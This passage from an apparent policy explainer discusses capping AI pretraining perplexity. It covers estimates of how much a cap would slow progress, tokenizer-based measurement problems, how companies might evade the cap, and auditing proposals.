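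Kaplan mainly worries that a cap on pretraining would push companies to do more reinforcement learning. According to The Rupture Brief, the reply warns that this "may be a more dangerous path". Kaplan also suggests placing outside evaluators inside the companies and using independent testers. Neither of OpenAI's essays includes such checks.

### How much a cap would slow progress

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a cap. The analysis covers 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. It predicts each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index from its release date and the perplexity of its base model, the version before later training. At the same base-model perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open-weight models overall.

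Progress at fixed perplexity was therefore about 52% as fast, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. If the result carried over to the leading companies, a cap could at most halve the rate of progress. The 13-month interval in the cyber example would lengthen to about 25 months, with a range of 18 to 38. Raising the token budget twentyfold would still eliminate the whole interval, because the cap would not affect models people already have.

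Ivanov is unsure whether the result would carry over, especially if a cap left later training and test-time compute as the only ways to improve. More money and effort would then go into both, which could make progress faster than estimated. The estimate could also be too high, because developers of open-weight models can train on the output of stronger models, which a cap would also hold back.

The limit would also be hard to enforce because each company measures loss on its own code. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word, which lowers the loss per token. If a text has a total loss of 900, a model that splits it into 1,000 tokens has an average loss of 0.90, while one that splits it into 1,200 has an average of 0.75. Only one would seem close to the limit, even though both predict the whole text equally well.

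Ivanov dealt with this problem by adjusting for the difference between tokens, and got much the same result on web pages, code and other text. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could easily build a shared test set.

Deliberate evasion is harder to prevent. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that assigns zero probability to any text containing the letter Z. Its perplexity on such text is infinite, yet it could be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that, but a company might change its tokens or training objective in less obvious ways. They suggest that auditors read the training code and data, and also train the model briefly to bring out any hidden abilities. This training is a form of elicitation, so a limit meant to avoid elicitation might still require it.

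A cap could also lead to a sudden gain later. Companies would keep finding better pretraining methods that they were not allowed to use fully. If someone stole those methods, or the companies lifted the cap all at once, several doublings might arrive together. In the interval model, three such doublings would shorten the interval by 3T months at once, as a large post-release gain does.

Larsen and colleagues still favour a cap with an independent referee, because a delay gives people more time to prepare and the companies could lift the limit gradually. They would prefer a rule that also restricts research on better pretraining methods, so that less unused progress builds up. They also think later training of today's base models may already be enough to produce an AI researcher better than any human, so a lasting slowdown would need limits on more than perplexity.
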